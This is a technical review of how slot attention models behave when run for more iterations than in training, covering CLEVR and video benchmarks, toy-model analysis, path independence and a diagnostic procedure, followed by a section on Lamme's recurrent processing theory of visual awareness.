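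The gain is larger on CLEVR10 partly because the CLEVR6 score can rise by at most 1.2 points before it reaches 100%. The two datasets also differ in both the number of objects and the number of slots, so comparing them can't show which of these makes extra iterations useful. Within each dataset, only the number of iterations changes, and the scores go up even though the decoder that draws the masks had only received slots from a third iteration during training. The later slots must therefore still be close enough to those for the decoder to handle them.

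Five iterations are not always enough to separate the objects in a scene. In a separate demonstration, Locatello and colleagues trained a model with eleven slots on CLEVR6 and ran it for five iterations on scenes with up to ten objects. They chose only scenes in which the objects had separated by the fifth iteration. They note that for some random starts the grouping still improved with further iterations, so the number needed depends on the random start as well as the scene.

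In the attention maps described earlier, made with four slots on CLEVR6, single objects already stand out at the second iteration, before these late gains. If most objects separate that early, the improvement beyond the third iteration probably comes from a minority of difficult objects or unlucky slot initializations.

### Crowded scenes gain the most

The property prediction results support this. Locatello and colleagues trained the property prediction model on CLEVR10 with ten slots and three iterations, then tested it with three to seven iterations. Average precision generally increased with more iterations. A prediction counts as correct only if the object's shape, material, colour and size are all right and its position is close enough to the true one.

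They then split the test images by number of objects and compared three iterations with five. The two extra iterations significantly improved the results for scenes with many objects and had little effect on scenes with few. This is a cleaner comparison than CLEVR6 against CLEVR10, because the model, weights and number of slots are the same throughout, and the training set included crowded scenes. The gain therefore can't come only from handling unfamiliar scenes better. But the model starts out making more mistakes in crowded scenes, so those scenes again have more room for improvement.

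A user who doesn't know how crowded the images will be could run five iterations on all of them. The extra computation is usually small because, as *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* points out, slot attention isn't the bottleneck in models with larger encoders.

### Positions can get worse

Positions had the most room to improve. With three iterations, the model reached an average precision of 94.3% when position was not considered, but only 10.8% when the prediction had to be within 0.25 units of the true position, and 0.9% within 0.125 units. Looking at individual predictions on difficult scenes, Locatello and colleagues found that more iterations typically made predictions more accurate but could make the position less accurate. They don't find this surprising, because they applied the loss only after the third iteration, and they state that generalisation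 to more iterations is not guaranteed.

One of their examples is a scene with ten objects, including a small purple rubber sphere. The table shows what the model predicted for the sphere after each iteration.

| Iteration | Predicted object | Distance from the true position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large cyan metal cylinder | 3.60 |
| 2 | Small green rubber sphere | 5.65 |
| 3 | Small cyan rubber sphere | 0.22 |
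| 4 | Small purple rubber sphere | 1.69 |
| 5 | Small purple rubber sphere | 0.22 |

At the third iteration, where training applied the loss, the sphere's position is good but its colour is wrong. The fourth iteration corrects the colour but puts the sphere 1.69 units from its true position. After the fifth, everything is correct. With a tolerance of 0.5 units, this prediction would count as an error after both the third and fourth iterations.

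The second prediction probably comes from a slot that has found no object, though Locatello and colleagues don't discuss this. Its coordinates, (−2.61, −2.59, −2.50), are close to (−3, −3, −3), the lowest corner of the coordinate range. When a training image has fewer than ten objects, they pad the list of targets with zeros, and they rescale coordinates so that 0 stands for −3. This scene has ten objects and ten slots, so no slot should be empty.

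The five predictions for the sphere may also come from different slots. If the matching algorithm pairs predictions with true objects again at each iteration, a sudden jump can mean that the sphere has been matched to a different slot. Either way, the changes affect anyone who uses the model's output.

The other nine objects in the scene are steadier. The next table summarises all ten. We calculated the counts and averages from the predictions that Locatello and colleagues printed.

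| Iteration | Objects with all attributes right | Mean distance | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.72 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.08 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Most of the improvement comes in the first three iterations. The purple sphere accounts for almost all of the increase in mean distance at the fourth iteration. Without it, the means for the last three iterations are 0.48, 0.50 and 0.45. Between the third and fifth iterations, five objects moved closer to their true positions, three ended at the same distance and two moved slightly further away.

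In this scene, the extra iterations corrected a mistake about one object and barely changed the typical position error. Locatello and colleagues picked this single scene by hand because it was difficult, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how often predictions fluctuate.

### Far beyond the training count

Locatello and colleagues used at most seven iterations in the property task, a little over twice the number used in training. A longer test used IODINE, the earlier model that matched slot attention on CLEVR6. Like slot attention, IODINE refines a set of slots repeatedly, but at each step it decodes the slots into an image, compares that image with the original and uses the comparison to update the slots.

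*Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference* (2019), which introduced IODINE, describes four models that were trained on CLEVR6 with one, two, four and six iterations and then run for 15. Segmentation and reconstruction kept improving beyond the number of iterations used in training, but the models began to diverge after about two to three times that number.

For a model trained with three iterations, that ratio would put the trouble between six and nine iterations, and the property test stopped at seven. The ratio may not carry over, because slot attention uses a different update and doesn't compare its slots with the image at every step. Still, IODINE's results are a reason not to assume that a curve rising at seven iterations will keep rising until fifty. They also show that a model can improve just past its training count and diverge later, so such improvement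 is weak evidence of a stable fixed point.

### Guided starts in video

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Guided Slot Attention for Unsupervised Video Object Segmentation*, found a plateau instead. Their model segments the most prominent object in a video. The task is called unsupervised because the model gets no hint about the object at test time, but it is trained on ground-truth masks.

The model has only two slots, one for the foreground and one for the background. A small network divides the frame into two rough regions, and the average features of each region serve as the guided starting slots, in place of random values. At every iteration, each slot attends only to the 16 features nearest to it, which is meant to keep similar-looking objects elsewhere in the scene from interfering.

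Lee and colleagues trained their model with three iterations and varied the number at test time on DAVIS-16, a standard set of real videos. The masks improved up to three iterations and did not change significantly after that. They conclude that the slots are sufficiently refined by then, and keep three because each further iteration takes time.

This fits the CLEVR results for sparse scenes, since separating one object from its background is an easy grouping problem. The guided starts probably matter too, because they already contain a rough answer and leave less for the iterations to improve. In the ablation, the average of region overlap and boundary accuracy was 83.7 without slot attention, 84.1 with slot attention from random starts, and 86.1 with guided starts.

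The plateau begins at exactly the number of iterations used in training, which makes it hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues measured only the masks, so the slots may have stopped moving, or they may still be moving in ways that don't affect the masks. Their update also differs enough from the original that the result is only weak evidence of how ordinary slot attention would behave with ten slots.

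### Photographs and pretrained features

Many current models use slot attention to group features from DINOv2, which stays frozen during training. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to fix the weights of such a trained model and test it on photographs with more iterations than it was trained with. The available results either don't go beyond the number of iterations used in training or change something else along with it.

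Zhao, Kannala and colleagues (2025), in *Slot Attention with Re-Initialization and Self-Distillation*, compared the attention masks from the first and third iterations and found that the later masks were better in 90% of cases. They used this difference to train a model called DIAS. They convert the final attention map into hard masks, match these to the slots of the first iteration, and add a loss that pushes the first map towards them. The model thus learns to reach its final grouping earlier.

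The benefit is small. On COCO, removing this loss from the full model lowered foreground ARI from 42.7 to 41.8 and ARI over all pixels from 22.1 to 21.4. The drop in foreground ARI is larger than the spread over three runs (0.2 and 0.5 points), but the drop in ARI over all pixels is not (0.8 and 1.7). DIAS also removes redundant slots before its last iteration, so the number of iterations is not the only reason its final masks differ from its first ones.

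Zhao and colleagues measured segmentation on COCO after each of the three iterations in their preheating experiments. The score rose steadily with and without preheating, but with preheating the masks were already good after the first iteration and ended up better than without it.

But the score plotted for photographs is the sum of four measures: ARI over all pixels, foreground ARI, mean best overlap and mean IoU. They were summed because the separate measures mostly showed cluttered trends from one iteration to the next. The sum is easier to read, but it hides which kinds of error the iterations reduce. It also counts overlap almost twice, since mean best overlap and mean IoU have nearly the same final values (33.4 and 31.8). The evidence that masks improve at every iteration is therefore weaker for photographs than for CLEVR.

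In these same models, the slots were still moving by about 18% of their size at the third iteration, so a fourth or tenth iteration would change them. A test with frozen weights could show whether this would also improve the masks.

#### Fewer iterations on later video frames

Video models usually carry their slots over from one frame to the next, so after the first frame the slots start close to the right objects. Zhao and colleagues use this in SmoothSA, which combines preheating with three iterations on the first frame and one on each later frame. A 20-frame clip then takes 22 iterations, compared with 60 at three per frame.

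They compared schedules on YTVIS, a set of real YouTube videos, and on MOVi-C, where the model receives the objects' bounding boxes in the first frame. Each score is the sum of ARI and foreground ARI in percent, so the maximum is 200, and is given with its spread over three runs.

| Iterations on the first frame, then on each later frame | YTVIS | MOVi-C |
|---|---|---|
| 3, then 1 | 105.6 ± 2.2 | 136.3 ± 7.1 |
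| 1, then 1 | 97.4 ± 11.4 | 133.9 ± 15.0 |
| 3, then 3 | 103.4 ± 6.8 | 132.7 ± 8.4 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that their schedule is the best of the three. It has the highest average on both datasets, but every difference is within the spread of the runs. The spread is largest when the first frame gets only one iteration, which suggests that some of those runs went badly wrong. Running only one iteration on later frames doesn't appear to reduce accuracy.

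The schedule seems to apply during training too, so this isn't a test with frozen weights. The argument for the schedule is about balancing the gradients from different frames, which matters only in training.

#### Better starts and fewer iterations

A second video study changes both the starting slots and the number of iterations. In *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that the early iterations mostly serve to locate the objects, and that DINOv2 features already contain this information, since patches of the same object have similar features. Their starting slots are patches that resemble their neighbours but not the average of the whole frame.

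The test used an existing video model, SlotContrast, on real YouTube videos. The usual version starts from learned slots that don't depend on the image.

| Starting slots | Iterations on the first frame, then on later frames | ARI, all pixels | Foreground ARI | Mean best overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the image | 3, then 2 | 32.1 ± 0.8 | 36.3 ± 0.2 | 29.9 ± 0.3 |
| Taken from the image | 1, then 1 | 34.6 ± 0.7 | 37.5 ± 0.5 | 31.2 ± 0.5 |

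One iteration from the new starts beats three from the usual ones on every measure. In four example videos, the masks from the usual starts took several iterations to settle around the objects, while those from the new starts were stable after one. Li and colleagues conclude that poor starts cause much of the need for repeated iterations. That is plausible, but the table doesn't include the new starts with three iterations or the usual starts with one, so it can't separate the effect of the starts from that of the iterations. The first of these missing rows would show whether extra iterations still help when the slots start in the right place.

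Another experiment by Li and colleagues gives indirect evidence about longer runs. SlotContrast normally uses a learned network to predict each frame's starting slots from the previous frame's slots. When they removed this network and passed the old slots on unchanged, ARI over all pixels was 33.0 instead of 32.1, a difference within the spread.

Without the network, the model keeps applying the slot attention update while the image slowly changes. With three iterations for the first frame and two for each later one, a 20-frame clip would go through 41 iterations. When the slots in consecutive frames were matched by similarity, every slot's best match was itself, so the slots kept their identities over many more than three iterations. The slots could behave differently on a still photograph, because each new video frame brings new features and the model was presumably trained with its slots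 passed on in this way.

Not all models use three iterations. *FORCE* (2026), a model that predicts how video scenes change when someone edits them, runs its slot module for ten iterations on frozen DINOv2 features, with five slots per frame. It would be easy to freeze the weights of a module like this and test it with one to thirty iterations.

### The measurements side by side

The last two rows of the table also change the training or the starting slots, so they don't isolate the number of test iterations.

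| Model | Training iterations | Test iterations | Data | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention, object discovery | 3 | 3 and more | CLEVR6, 7 slots | Foreground ARI | Rises above 98.8% |
| Same model | 3 | 3 and more | CLEVR10, 11 slots | Foreground ARI | Rises more than on CLEVR6 |
| Slot attention, property prediction | 3 | 3 to 7 | CLEVR10, 10 slots | Average precision | Generally rises; positions sometimes get worse |
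| Same model, by number of objects | 3 | 3 and 5 | CLEVR10, 10 slots | Average precision | Rises for crowded scenes, hardly changes for sparse ones |
| IODINE | 1, 2, 4 or 6 | Up to 15 | CLEVR6 | Segmentation and reconstruction | Improves at first, diverges at two to three times the training count |
| Guided slot attention | 3 | Below and above 3 | DAVIS-16 videos | Mask quality | Rises up to 3, then flat |
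| SmoothSA, images | 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | COCO, DINOv2 features | Sum of four segmentation scores | Rises at each iteration |
| DIAS study | 3 | 1 and 3 | DINOv2 features | Attention masks | Third iteration better than first in 90% of cases |
| SmoothSA, video | Apparently as in testing | 3 then 1, 1 then 1, 3 then 3 | YTVIS and MOVi-C | ARI plus foreground ARI | Differences within the spread |
| SlotContrast with starts from the image | Apparently as in testing | 1 per frame, against 3 then 2 | YouTube videos, DINOv2 features | ARI, foreground ARI, overlap | Better with fewer iterations and better starts |

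## Why do extra iterations help in some cases and hurt in others?

Four explanations fit the measurements. Hard scenes may need more than three iterations to settle, and this is the only one of the four problems that extra iterations fix. If the training loss is applied after the third iteration, the slots may be right at that point and drift afterwards. The slots may settle into a wrong grouping, which further iterations only sharpen. Or they may settle into a sensible grouping that lacks something the rest of the model needs.

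### Hard scenes need more time

In the two-slot toy model at sharpness b = 2, the slots end at ±0.9575, but how long they take depends on how far apart they start. (All toy-model numbers here and below are our own calculations, not published results.)

| Iteration | Start at 0.1 | Start at 0.01 | Residual for the start at 0.01, with slots of length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.010 | |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.020 | 0.1% |
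| 2 | 0.375 | 0.040 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.636 | 0.080 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.854 | 0.158 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 0.936 | 0.306 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 0.954 | 0.546 | 2.4% |
| 7 | 0.957 | 0.798 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.957 | 0.921 | 1.2% |

Slots that start at ±0.01 are nearly tied. After three iterations they are only at ±0.08, so a decoder would receive almost the same vector twice. After seven, they are at ±0.80. While the gap between the slots is small, it roughly doubles with each iteration, so a start ten times closer to the tie needs about 3.3 more iterations. Lower sharpness also slows the separation. From 0.01, a slot passes 0.5 at the sixth iteration when b = 2 and at the eleventh when b = 1.5.

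Crowded scenes plausibly produce more near-ties. Two identical cubes side by side have features that differ in little except position, so two slots can divide the cubes only if the slots differ along those few position directions. A random start can easily leave that difference small. If the difference follows a normal distribution, it falls within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero about 8% of the time. A scene with ten objects has more such pairs than a scene with three. *Improving Object-centric Learning with Query Optimization* similarly argues that slots with similar random starts compete for the same objects. This explanation fits well with the gains that Locatello and colleagues saw in crowded scenes, and with the random starts whose grouping was still improving after five iterations.

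The last column of the table shows that a small residual doesn't always mean the slots have converged. In this case, both features, and therefore both slots, also have a second coordinate equal to 10. This adds the same amount to both slots' scores, so the slots separate exactly as before. But the slots are now long vectors, and the residual measures change relative to length, so it starts at 0.1%, rises to 2.5% and then falls. A program that stopped once the residual dropped below 1% would stop immediately, at the tie.

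### Training for a deadline

Unrolled training with a loss after the third iteration rewards whatever makes the third state good. That state need not be a fixed point.

Suppose the toy model is trained to move a slot from 0.1 to 0.636 in three iterations. Training the sharpness then leads to b = 2, where the loss is zero. But the slot keeps moving after the third iteration, reaching 0.854 at the fourth and 0.957 by the seventh, about 50% above the target. With b = 1.18, the update has its fixed point at 0.636, but it is slow. The slot gets only to 0.16 in three iterations and needs 17 to reach 0.60. A loss at the third iteration therefore favours the fast update that overshoots.

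The same model also shows how extra iterations can help one image and hurt another. With b = 2 and a target of 0.636, going from three iterations to six raises the error from 0 to 0.32 for the start at 0.1 and lowers it from 0.56 to 0.09 for the start at 0.01. The average error falls, so reporting only the average would hide the harm to the easy case.

If the deadline is the cause, the score should peak near the number of training iterations, and models trained with different numbers should peak in different places. IODINE roughly fits this pattern, as it diverges at two to three times its number of training iterations. The model also drifts slightly in the difficult scene that Locatello and colleagues printed. It places a large cyan sphere 0.66 units from its true position after the third iteration, 0.70 after the fourth and 0.73 after the fifth.

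In principle, implicit training reduces the pressure to produce good slots by a fixed iteration, because it can use many more forward iterations (as many as needed, according to Chang and colleagues). But its gradient still comes from a loss at one particular iteration. If the slots are changing at that iteration, running more can still make them worse.

### Settling into the wrong grouping

The original toy model has only one way to divide its features, apart from swapping the slots. Four features at the corners of a rectangle, (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), can be divided in two ways. The better grouping separates left from right. Separating top from bottom joins features that are farther apart, so their total squared distance from the group centres is 16 instead of 4.

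With b = 2, both groupings are attractors. In the table below, one slot starts at the position shown and the other at its mirror image through the centre.

| Iteration | Start shifted sideways by 0.05 | Start shifted sideways by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.05, 0.50) | (0.01, 0.50) |
| 1 | (0.17, 0.75) | (0.03, 0.76) |
| 2 | (0.30, 0.82) | (0.05, 0.91) |
| 3 | (0.57, 0.71) | (0.04, 0.94) |
| 4 | (1.70, 0.15) | (0.03, 0.95) |
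| 5 | (2.00, 0.00) | (0.02, 0.96) |

Through the second iteration, both runs group top with top and bottom with bottom. The first run then switches to the better grouping. The second run never does, because near the wrong attractor each iteration shrinks the sideways shift by about a third. The second run's residual goes to zero, and the upper slot's share of the top right feature rises from 89% to 98%. Extra iterations therefore strengthen the wrong grouping, and only a different start would help.

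The best evidence that trained networks do this comes from puzzle solvers. Ren and Liu found two kinds of failure when HRM attempts hard Sudokus: the state either wanders or oscillates, or it converges to a fixed point that isn't the solution. They interpret these fixed points as local optima of a measure that counts conflicts in the grid. HRM always starts from the same state, so they varied the input and the trained model instead. Together with the easier training puzzles, this raised accuracy from 55.0% to 96.9%.

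*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) tested whether a stuck network can recover. It examined 239 failures in which the state had almost stopped changing, with every relative residual in the last 16 updates at or below 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The researchers made 602 variants of these inputs, each with a compatible guess at a missing entry. Continuing from the stuck state solved none of the variants, while a fresh start solved 445 (73.9%). Both runs had the guess, so the difference is due to the starting state. The guess mattered too, since incompatible guesses led to a solution only 10.1% of the time. Stuck states were a minority of the failures, as the same analysis counted 4,073 in which the state was still moving.

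A new start can't repair a model whose weights encode the wrong kind of grouping. One of the five models that Locatello and colleagues trained on Tetrominoes divided every image into stripes. In *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention*, two of five training runs with each of the paper's new normalisations produced models that divided CLEVR images by location instead of by object.

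### A settled state that doesn't suit the task

The slots may also converge, whatever their starting values, to a grouping that is reasonable as clustering but works poorly for the task. In the scene shown by Locatello and colleagues, the model correctly identifies a small red sphere from the second iteration on. It places the sphere at (−2.25, −1.45, 0.32) after the fourth iteration and at (−2.26, −1.45, 0.32) after the fifth, so the prediction has almost stopped moving but is still 0.63 units from the true position. More iterations are unlikely to correct this error.

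An extreme case is the energy-based rule from Joy and colleagues, which lowers its energy at every step and ends with one or two active slots. A clustering objective does not guarantee that its optimum keeps the information a decoder needs.

This explanation and the deadline explanation both predict that a settled state scores badly. To tell them apart, one could freeze the slot module, run it until it settles, and retrain only the decoder or classifier on the settled slots. If the score recovers, the slots held the information and the old decoder or classifier was adapted to an earlier state. If it doesn't, the settled slots lack the information.

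### Does the end state depend on the start?

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, connect gains from extra iterations to a property they call path independence. A model is path independent if, for a given input, it ends in the same long-run behaviour whatever state it starts from. For example, repeating x → (x + 1)/2 leads to 1 from any starting value, so that rule is path independent, whereas the result of repeating x → x + 1 depends on the starting value and the number of steps. They hypothesise that path-independent models can use extra test-time iterations to solve harder problems, while other models get worse when run for more iterations than in training.

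Their measure, the asymptotic alignment score, takes two rounds to compute. The first runs the model on a batch of inputs from its usual start until it settles. The second runs each input again, starting from the end state of a different input. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two end states for the same input. A score of 1 means that the start made no difference to the direction of the end states.

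The networks trained on small problems and were tested on larger ones, which need more iterations. One task was to trace the path through a maze, with 9 × 9 mazes in training. Another, prefix sum, was to compute the running parity of a string of bits. Networks with high scores gained accuracy as iterations increased, while those with low scores lost accuracy beyond their training depth.

One stress test used an optimiser to search for starting states that would make a network give wrong answers. A maze network with a score of 0.32 was 87% accurate from its usual start and 0% accurate from these adversarial starts. A network with a score of 1.00 stayed at 100%.

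A correlation alone could reflect some other difference between the networks, so Anil and colleagues also retrained 12 prefix-sum networks in ways meant to change path independence. Starting half of the training examples from random noise, or varying the number of training iterations, raised both the alignment score and the accuracy. Penalizing agreement between end states lowered both. These changes may also affect training in other ways, but the results are good evidence that path independence and accuracy rise and fall together.

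A network can also be path independent without converging. One maze network had a residual of 11.83 on mazes of its training size, far from convergence, but still had an alignment score of 0.96. Another ended in repeating cycles that differed between two solvers, yet it solved more than 99.9% of its test mazes with either one. By this account, a slot attention model whose slots are still changing at the third iteration could benefit from more iterations, as long as different initial slots lead to the same result.

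Anil and colleagues did not test slot attention, and we know of no published alignment score for it. To compute a useful score, one would first have to match the slots of the two end states. A module that separates objects has a fixed point for every ordering of its slots, so it can't be path independent in the strict sense. In the two-slot toy model, the two labellings describe the same grouping but have a cosine similarity of −1, the worst possible score.

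Two other problems remain after matching. A module whose slots always merge is perfectly path independent but useless. Also, unlike a maze with one correct path, a photograph can have several defensible segmentations. A model that sometimes returns a whole cup and sometimes its handle and bowl separately would get a low path-independence score without having failed.

#### Later work on iterations and restarts

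*Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) extends the idea to models with several attractors per input. It compares two ways to use extra computation, running one trajectory longer or starting several from random states, and predicts when each should help. If no attractor gives the right answer, neither method helps. If right and wrong attractors coexist, restarts help most. If the right attractor is hard to reach, restarts help, and longer runs help the trajectories that enter its basin. If the right attractor is broad and stable, longer runs are enough.

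Huang and colleagues trained their model with at most 16 iterations, and it kept improving when run for more than 1,024. With restarts as well, it solved 99.8% of Sudoku-Extreme. Restarts helped only after about four iterations, because trajectories need time to reach an attractor. To choose among restarts, they keep the trajectories that converge best. This works when low residuals go with right answers, as they did on these puzzles, but it would fail in the rectangle example because both attractors have a residual of zero.

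*C-voting* (2026) instead uses the model's confidence to choose between random starts, and notes that restarts, unlike extra iterations, can run in parallel. But in the rectangle example, confidence also rises in the wrong grouping, so it is no safer a guide. Reconstruction error may be a better criterion for an object discovery model. Locatello and colleagues note that it easily identifies their striped model. On ClevrTex, however, reconstruction error predicted segmentation quality poorly.

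Random starts in training don't always help. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) compared them with starting from the input in language models that repeat the same layers. Random starts raised the score on one benchmark by 3.34 points but lowered it on four others by more than a point, and starting from the input did better on six out of ten. The comparison did not measure path independence or run the models for more iterations than in training, so it doesn't contradict Anil and colleagues.

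### Slot counts and background pixels

Some apparent effects of iterations may have other causes, such as the number of slots, which Locatello and colleagues raised together with the number of objects in their CLEVR10 test. *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention* shows that the number of slots matters by itself. In its experiments, the standard model was trained on CLEVR6 with seven slots and always tested with five iterations, and its foreground ARI fell when it had more than nine slots at test time.

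They trace this to the weighted mean, which generally does not preserve the fraction of features assigned to each slot. Replacing the mean with a weighted sum divided by the total number of features keeps that information, and scores held up much better with extra slots. With eleven slots, this version did better regardless of the number of objects.

The large gain from extra iterations on CLEVR10 may come from separating objects that the first three iterations left together, or from undoing some of the damage caused by surplus slots. Running the model with seven, nine and eleven slots, each for three to ten iterations on the same images, would show which. The property prediction test is less affected by this problem because it used ten slots for both sparse and crowded scenes, although the sparse scenes then had more empty slots.

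With a weighted sum, the number of active slots can change during the iterations. Under the unnormalised rule of Joy and colleagues, slots shrink to zero one after another, and each disappearance takes longer than the last. The grouping looks stable between disappearances, so a flat stretch in a curve doesn't prove that the grouping won't change later.

Foreground ARI also doesn't measure changes in the background, and including the background can change which method scores higher. In the normalisation study, models trained with seven slots ran on MOVi-D, a dataset with up to 23 objects per scene. The weighted sum scored higher than the weighted mean on foreground ARI, 0.797 to 0.741. With background pixels included, its score was slightly lower, 0.242 against 0.253, and varied a great deal between training runs.

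The ARI over all pixels depends heavily on whether one slot takes the whole background, which happened in only one of five models that Locatello and colleagues trained with eleven slots. It is therefore safer to compare different numbers of iterations within one trained model than across models, and to add an overlap measure such as mBO.

### Losses at every iteration

A direct remedy for training that only requires good slots at the last iteration is to decode the slots after every iteration and apply the loss each time. If the second and third states must both match the same target, a good second state has to stay good after one more update. Training then favours an update that leaves correct slots unchanged. Because all iterations share the same weights, this should carry over to a fourth and fifth iteration, though this isn't guaranteed.

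Locatello and colleagues propose applying a loss at every iteration to address both the slow training with more than three iterations and the position errors at test time. They write that this could improve accuracy but would require more computation. The decoder or classifier would have to run at every iteration, which adds little computation for a classifier but a substantial amount for a decoder that produces one image per slot. Even higher accuracy wouldn't show that the predictions stay the same when the model runs for more iterations.

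HRM is trained with a loss after every segment, yet Ren and Liu found that it often overwrote correct answers on easy puzzles. Training on nearly solved puzzles fixed this. The equivalent for slot attention would be to start some training runs from slots that are already good, so that the update learns to preserve them. Another option, which needs no extra decoding, is to vary the number of training iterations at random, as Anil and colleagues did.

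### A procedure for a trained model

The following test needs a trained model, a few hundred labelled images and no further training.

1. Freeze the weights and fix the number of slots. Run each image for 30 iterations, and record the residual, the foreground ARI, an overlap measure that penalises masks spreading into the background, and the task's own score after every iteration.
2. Repeat this from ten random starts per image, and from the final slots of a different image.
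3. Match the slots of each pair of end states and compare them.
4. Split the results by the number of objects. Then repeat the run with a different number of slots.

For the comparison of end states, this function matches the slots and returns their average similarity:

```python
import torch
from scipy.optimize import linear_sum_assignment

def matched_similarity(a, b):              # two K × D sets of final slots
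    a, b = a - a.mean(0), b - b.mean(0)    # remove what all slots share
    sim = torch.cosine_similarity(a[:, None], b[None], dim=-1)
    i, j = linear_sum_assignment(-sim.detach().cpu().numpy())
    return sim[i, j].mean()
```

Subtracting the mean matters because slots with a large common component have a high cosine similarity even when they represent different objects. In the toy model with the extra coordinate of 10, two slots on opposite sides have a cosine similarity of 0.98. When all slots have merged, the subtraction leaves only noise, so it is also worth checking how far apart the slots are. Surplus slots that hold bits of background can lower the similarity without affecting the objects, and comparing the masks shows whether this has happened.

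Results on single images are more informative than averages. Ren and Liu found that HRM's loss, averaged over puzzles, fell smoothly from segment to segment, but on a single hard puzzle it typically stayed flat for many segments and then dropped to zero almost at once. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026), a study of transformers that repeat their layers, suggests two useful things to record: the iteration at which an answer is first correct and whether it stays correct.

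| Residual | Score as iterations increase | End states from different starts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, or rising before it falls | Keeps rising past the training count, most in crowded scenes | Become more alike with more iterations | Unfinished settling |
| Still noticeable at the training count | Peaks near the training count, then falls | Alike | Training for a deadline |
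| Near zero | Flat, but differs between starts on the same image | Fall into distinct groups | Wrong attractor |
| Near zero | Flat and low, or good masks with a poor task score | Alike | Settled state doesn't suit the task |

A model can show several of these patterns, on different images or at different iterations, as the toy model did from its two starts. If the residual is near zero and the end states agree but the score has fallen since the third iteration, the table can't distinguish a deadline from a poor settled state. Retraining the decoder on the settled slots would distinguish them.

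## What does recurrent processing theory claim about sustained activity and awareness?

In his writing on recurrent processing theory, Lamme sets no minimum time for which the feedback and lateral signals in visual cortex must continue for awareness to occur. The theory therefore does not require neural activity to reverberate until it reaches a stable state. If it did, a network that settles into an attractor would be a natural model of visual awareness.

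### The feedforward sweep and what follows it

The brain has about 30 to 40 visual areas, arranged roughly in a hierarchy. Primary visual cortex, or V1, is near the bottom. Each of its neurons responds to simple features in one small patch of the image, called the neuron's receptive field. Neurons in higher areas respond to larger regions and more complex things, such as faces. When a new image reaches the eye, activity spreads up this hierarchy at about 10 ms per level and reaches most of the brain within 100 to 150 ms.

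Lamme and Roelfsema (2000), in *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, call this first pass the feedforward sweep. They point out that it doesn't fully determine how neurons respond, because horizontal connections within an area and feedback from higher areas keep changing what a neuron is tuned to after its first spikes. Recurrent processing is the activity that these connections carry.

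The first spikes of the feedforward sweep already distinguish motion, depth, colour, shape and even faces, and the sweep can prepare a movement. But Lamme holds that it is unconscious however far it travels through the brain. Neurons in anaesthetised animals respond to both simple and complex features, and images that people fail to see can activate face areas or frontal regions that inhibit an action.

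In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), defenders of five theories state their positions. Lamme classifies visual processing along two axes. The first is depth, or how far activity spreads from visual areas towards frontal areas, which depends on attention. The second is whether the activity is purely feedforward or includes recurrence.

| | Activity stays in visual areas | Activity extends to frontal areas |
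|---|---|---|
| Feedforward only | Extracts features; unconscious | Can prepare or inhibit actions; unconscious |
| Recurrent | Groups features into objects; conscious experience ("seeing") | Adds attention, working memory and report ("knowing") |

Lamme holds that experience begins in the lower left cell, where recurrence is still local to visual cortex, and that widespread recurrence adds the ability to report the experience. Here he disagrees with global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when a network spanning the brain selects it and makes it available to many processes at once. In his later paper *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018), Lamme asks whether visual consciousness is about seeing or about knowing that you see.

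The cells overlap in time. In the 2025 account, feedforward feature extraction lasts until about 100 ms, the sweep may reach frontal motor areas at about 200 ms, and local recurrence begins around the same time. A late signal may therefore still be feedforward, so experimenters need something other than timing to tell feedforward and recurrent signals apart.

### Evidence from textures, masks and magnetic pulses

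One way is to keep the input to a neuron constant and change only what surrounds it. An image made of short line segments appears to contain a square if the segments in a square region are oriented differently from the rest. The image can be arranged so that a V1 neuron's receptive field contains exactly the same segments in two conditions, once as part of the square and once as part of the background. The neuron's first response is the same in both, but later it fires more when its segments belong to the square. The segments in its receptive field can't supply that information, so it must come from neighbouring neurons or from higher areas. Lamme and his co-workers found this figure-ground modulation in awake monkeys and not in anaesthetised ones.

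Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme (2001), in *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex*, studied trials in which an awake monkey missed a stimulus that should be easy to see. On those trials, the part of the V1 response that comes more than 100 ms after the stimulus was selectively suppressed. Because other evidence suggests that this late part depends on feedback, they assign recurrence a specific role in perception. The result is a correlation, though, and a lapse of attention could both weaken the feedback and make the monkey miss the stimulus.

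In backward masking, experimenters briefly show a target image and soon after it a second image, the mask, which can make the target invisible. Even when people can't detect the target, it activates V1, higher visual areas, and parts of frontal and motor cortex. But this activity lasts only about as long as the target is on the screen, and the delayed signals that probably reflect feedback are missing. A common explanation is that early areas are already processing the mask when feedback about the target reaches them.

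Masking shortens the response as well as cutting off feedback, so visibility might depend on the total amount of activity rather than on feedback. Another way of hiding a stimulus also suggests this. If the two eyes see the same shape in opposite colours, the shape vanishes when the views fuse, but the brain areas that respond to its visible version still respond, only more weakly. Lamme's 2006 statement of the theory, *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness*, includes a table of the evidence that lists "activity above a threshold" next to recurrence as a conclusion researchers have drawn from masking.

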